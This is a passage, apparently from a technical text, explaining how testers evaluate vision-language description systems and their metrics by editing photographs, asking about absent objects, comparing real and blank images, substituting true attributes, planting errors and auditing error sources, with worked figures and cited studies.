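Human labels and verifiers' verdicts can both be wrong about what a photograph shows. Testers can avoid part of this problem by editing the photograph themselves. If they change a V-neck to a sweetheart neckline, they know the correct neckline before the system describes it. They can also correct the attributes that a system predicted, or plant wrong ones to test whether a metric detects them.

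### Editing the photograph

For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs to contradict what a model would predict. One model wrote the editing instructions, another made the edits, and people checked the results. In 639 of the images, an object has an unusual attribute, such as quills on a squirrel. In another 1,595, something expected is missing, such as the wheels of a skateboard.

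All the models tested had open weights, and the best score on the unusual attributes was 63.4%. Average accuracy was 78.1% when the question first stated what is normal, but 22.5% when it offered two wrong options, such as "soft and grey or liquid". A model could recognize the quills and still be marked wrong for picking one of the wrong options, so the scores partly measure how well models handle misleading questions.

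Editing the photograph tests the whole path from image to text, so a wrong description alone doesn't show which part failed. In a system like Singh's, which predicts attributes before it writes, the tester can find out by looking at both outputs. Suppose the tester changes a V-neck to a sweetheart neckline. If the system still predicts "V-neck", the attribute predictor has failed. If the prediction changes to "sweetheart" but the description still mentions a V-neck, the text generator has failed.

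### Asking about something that isn't there

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, generated 800 images, each missing what its question asks about. The images include badges with blurred or blank names, clocks with no readable time, and scenes without an expected object, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. If a model gives a name or time, or answers that the object is present, its answer counts as a hallucination.

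Nine open-weight models answered five versions of each question, from a neutral request to a demand. Their average hallucination rates ranged from about 2% for Gemma-4-E4B-IT to 52% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. The paper's rates for individual versions, however, imply an average of at least 3% for Gemma. Pressure usually raised the rate, for example from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Some of this increase may have occurred because the model followed its instructions. The strongest prompt about missing objects instructed the model to answer "present" unless it was completely certain that the object was absent. A model with even slight doubt that the object was absent should therefore have answered "present", but the test counted that answer as a hallucination.

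The test also has no images in which the answer is available, so a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. POPE avoids this by asking about equal numbers of present and absent objects.

Generated images don't always follow the design, either. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the images, 717 of the 800 passed, but the reported hallucination rates cover all 800. If some of the 83 that failed show a readable time or the object in question, the test counted correct answers as errors.

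### Comparing a real image with a blank one

A model that calls a denim jacket leather may have misread the photograph, or it may associate jackets with leather. To separate these causes, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) asked three small vision-language models the same yes-or-no questions about colours, materials and states, both with a real photograph and with a plain grey image. The main analysis used 3,597 questions per model, all with the correct answer "no".

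A model calculates a score for each possible next word. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes", so the model answers "yes" when this margin is positive. With a blank image, the margin shows which answer the model would give from the question alone. Suppose the margin for "Is the jacket leather?" is −0.5 with a blank image and +1.2 with a photograph of a denim jacket. The model would correctly answer "no" from the question alone, so its wrong answer comes from how it processed the photograph.

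The blank-image margin had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.18 with false "yes" answers, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the real-image margin. The real-image correlations are high largely because the real-image margin determines the answer. The models gave no false "yes" in the 278 cases where the blank image favoured "yes" and the real one favoured "no", but this result adds little because a real-image margin that favours "no" always produces the answer "no".

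The low correlations are better evidence against language habits as the main cause, but they are also limited, because the blank-image margin for a question is the same whichever photograph goes with it. The margin therefore can't explain why a model is wrong about one jacket and right about another.

Comparing words avoids this problem. The model gave more false "yes" answers about colours that it favoured without a photograph, with a correlation of 0.42 across 49 words. For materials, the correlation was 0.03. Language habits therefore seem to explain some of the errors about colour, but few if any about materials.

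Zhang and colleagues then tried to correct the answers by subtracting a multiple of the blank-image margin. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced false "yes" answers about colour from 33.8% to 22.2% but left those about materials at 15.7%. The published figures imply that the correction also reduced the share of true colours the model accepted from 84% to 72%, and overall accuracy on colours rose only from 73.9% to 75.1%.

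The blank image needs no labels, but the image it is compared with still does. According to the labels, Qwen wrongly answered "yes" to "steel" in 20 cases, but the object was visibly metallic in 18 of them. Without the doubtful labels, the error rate for steel fell from 45.5% to 4.5%, while the rate for rubber stayed at 44.4%.

### Replacing predicted attributes with true ones

To measure how much prediction errors harm the generated text, a tester can keep the same photograph and give the text generator the true attributes instead of the predicted ones. If nothing else changes, any improvement comes from the corrected attributes.

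System B, the earlier example, made 200 false claims out of 1,000 when 300 of its predictions were wrong. It turned 20 of its 700 right predictions, or about 3%, into false claims. At the same rate, it would make about 29 false claims if it received 1,000 true attributes. Prediction errors would then account for about 171 of the original 200, so the developer should improve the attribute predictor first.

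In *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) ran this kind of test on a system that diagnoses skin lesions. An image model, MONET, predicts clinical concepts, which are visible features of the lesion. A language model then uses these concepts to choose between melanoma and a harmless mole. The researchers replaced all of MONET's concepts with those in the dataset's annotations.

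The table gives balanced accuracy across melanomas and moles. The last column comes from a separate test with another concept predictor, ExpLICD.

| Language model | Test images | MONET's concepts | Annotated concepts | ExpLICD's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMed | PH² | 64.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| MMed | Derm7pt | 60.5% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| MMed | HAM10000 | 61.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Mistral 7B | PH² | 67.2% | 73.4% | 77.4% |
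| Mistral 7B | Derm7pt | 67.9% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | HAM10000 | 53.5% | 58.0% | 75.5% |

The same corrections raised accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points with MMed, a medical language model, but by only 5 to 6 points with Mistral. How much a prediction error reduces accuracy therefore also depends on how the language model uses the list.

These gains don't come only from corrected mistakes, because MONET and the annotators used different vocabularies. ExpLICD also has its own vocabulary, and in four of the six cases its predictions led to better diagnoses than the annotated concepts did. That would be surprising if the two lists differed only in accuracy, which suggests that the choice of vocabulary affects the diagnoses too. A cleaner test would keep one vocabulary and change only the wrong entries.

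The new information also has to be true of the image. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes captions for an image and a second identifies the class, such as a bird species, from the captions alone. The researchers took images from the 20 classes the system most often got wrong and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points across three datasets, including a rise from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

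But Cagliyan and colleagues added the phrase whether or not the image showed the feature. If the top phrase for a species were "bright red breast", it would go into the caption even for a bird photographed from behind. The phrase could therefore give away the species without correcting any mistake. The experiment does support their claim that editing the caption changes the classification. To estimate how much caption errors harm classification, they would need to correct only statements that the image contradicts.

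Even with a clean replacement, the test measures how the system performs with help. *Zugwise* (2026) describes a system that reads handwritten chess scoresheets. In one test, the developers supplied the correct move whenever the system got stuck, so they could study every difficult point in a game. They did not report the share of games "solved" this way, because the figure would have reflected the source of the correct moves rather than the system.

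### Planting errors to test a metric

Testers can also plant errors and check whether a metric detects them. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in known ways and scored them again. A metric failed if the damaged texts scored at least as high as the originals. The default version of MAUVE, which compares generated texts with human ones, lost only 1.3% of its score when ten random tokens replaced the start of each text, but 99.4% when they replaced the end. UniEval, which uses a language model to judge summaries, gave real summaries an average of 0.864, but gave 0.905 to a short text consisting only of the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary.

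Some metrics react only slightly to errors. *CTest-Metric* (2026) reports that when descriptions of CT scans contained multiple errors, the GREEN score fell by 0.61, but BERTScore fell by only 0.02.

Both tests put the errors into the finished text. Singh's metric could pass such a test, since it is designed to find text that contradicts the predicted attributes. To expose its weakness, the tester has to plant the errors one step earlier:

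1. Collect garments whose attributes people have verified, and list the attributes.
2. Change some entries, for example from "deep V-neck" to "sweetheart", and give the altered lists to the text generator as its predictions.
3. Count how many of the planted values appear in the generated text.
4. Compare the text with the altered lists, and then with the verified attributes.

For the black dress, the altered list might be "black, sleeveless, sweetheart". If the description repeats all three values, the internal score is 0%, but one of the three claims is false.

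The next table shows the test applied to 1,000 claims, assuming that the text is otherwise accurate and gives the true value whenever it doesn't repeat a planted one.

| Where the tester plants 100 errors | Planted errors in the text | Text that contradicts the list | Text that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| In the predicted attributes | 100 | 0% | 10% |
| In the predicted attributes | 86 | 1.4% | 8.6% |
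| In the predicted attributes | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| In the finished text | 100 | 10% | 10% |

If the text repeats every planted value, the internal score stays at 0% while the real error rate rises to 10%.

Counting the planted values in the text is essential because some generators ignore them. The figures of 86 and 10 match the behaviour of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Claude Sonnet in Deng and colleagues' tests, described earlier. If only 10 planted errors reach the text, the internal score rises to 9%. All 90 flagged claims are true, but a careless tester might conclude that the metric had found most of the planted errors.

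A planted value also has to be clear enough to mislead. Deng and colleagues checked this by giving three models the wrong text without the image. The models' accuracy was 16% to 19%, compared with 67% to 78% when they had only the image.

The metric must compare the text with the altered list, just as it would compare text with wrong predictions in a working system. Comparing the text with the original list would make the check external. The earlier test with shuffled SHAP tables could flag every narrative because it made this kind of external comparison.

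Real prediction errors are more likely where the photograph is hard to read and the generator can't easily correct them, so they may reach the text more often than planted errors.

A metric's score should also stay the same when a change to the text doesn't alter its meaning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ReEvalMed* that existing metrics for radiology reports penalized harmless variations too heavily and failed to distinguish clinically significant errors. Someone testing a metric on clothing listings could change "sleeveless" to "without sleeves" and check that the score doesn't change.

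People need to check how serious the planted errors are. *RadMatch* (2026) describes radiology reports with planted errors that were all supposed to be clinically significant. Radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing where the errors were, and rated 71% of the hallucinations they found as insignificant. If a metric is meant to reflect clinical importance, its score may be correct to change only slightly in response to those errors.

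### Assigning errors to a stage

An audit can trace naturally occurring errors to the part of a system that caused them. In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) audited their own method for checking whether generated images match their prompts. The method uses an object detector to draw boxes around objects in the image, then uses language and vision-language models to match the boxes to the prompt and read attributes such as colour. Four experts inspected 24,012 boxes and found errors in 820.

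| Source of the error | Boxes | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone (perception) | 501 | 61% |
| Matching or attribute reading alone | 253 | 31% |
| Both | 66 | 8% |

The evaluator made these mistakes, not the image generators. The counts can help decide which part of the evaluator to improve first. A perfect detector would remove the 501 perception errors, but the 66 boxes with both kinds of error would probably still be wrong.

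About 97% of the boxes were correct, but this figure leaves out objects the detector missed. There could be many of these, and the number seems to depend on the terms the detector is given. A language model supplies related terms, such as "seabird" for "albatross", and matches the detector's labels to the prompt. Without these steps, scores fell by 43% to 76%. Even with them, and with most boxes correct, the final scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.22, or 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues didn't round the average ratings.

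A developer of a listing system can do a similar audit by recording the true attribute, the predicted attribute and the text for each claim. This is harder for a model that produces an answer directly from an image. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to classify such errors from the models' written reasoning. In half of the errors about unusual attributes, the reasoning gave the usual attribute without a proper examination of the image. In 13%, it first described the unusual feature and then included a reason to dismiss it.

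Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, so these classifications need testing. *ChemExplain* (2026) tests them on chemistry questions that include images. The researchers classified errors from the models' reasoning, then gave the models expert-verified information. Descriptions of the chemical structures corrected perception errors, and chemical facts corrected gaps in knowledge. Neither had a significant effect on the other kind of error. A third kind, in which a model misjudged which feature was mainly responsible for an effect, mostly persisted even when the models received both.

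### How far edited inputs represent ordinary ones

A model's error rate on edited images doesn't estimate its error rate on ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues edited the wheels out of images of skateboards because models associate the two, but few skateboards in ordinary photographs lack wheels. A model that does badly on their images could still describe a normal catalogue well. The tests are better for comparing models, or for finding out whether a model uses the image when a learned association is wrong.

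Editing a photograph usually changes it less than generating a new image does. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026), edited images averaged 94.7 for similarity to the originals on a standard score from the image model CLIP, while fully synthetic images averaged 72.9. But an edited image can be very similar overall and still have blurred fabric around the new neckline. To check whether such flaws affect accuracy, a tester could redraw some V-necks as V-necks. If accuracy falls on those photographs too, the editing itself is causing errors.

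As with the verifiers discussed earlier, good results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, gives the same warning. Planted attributes are more realistic if they resemble the mistakes the predictor usually makes. If a labelled sample shows that the predictor often confuses V-necks with sweetheart necklines but rarely with turtlenecks, the planted errors should occur in similar proportions.
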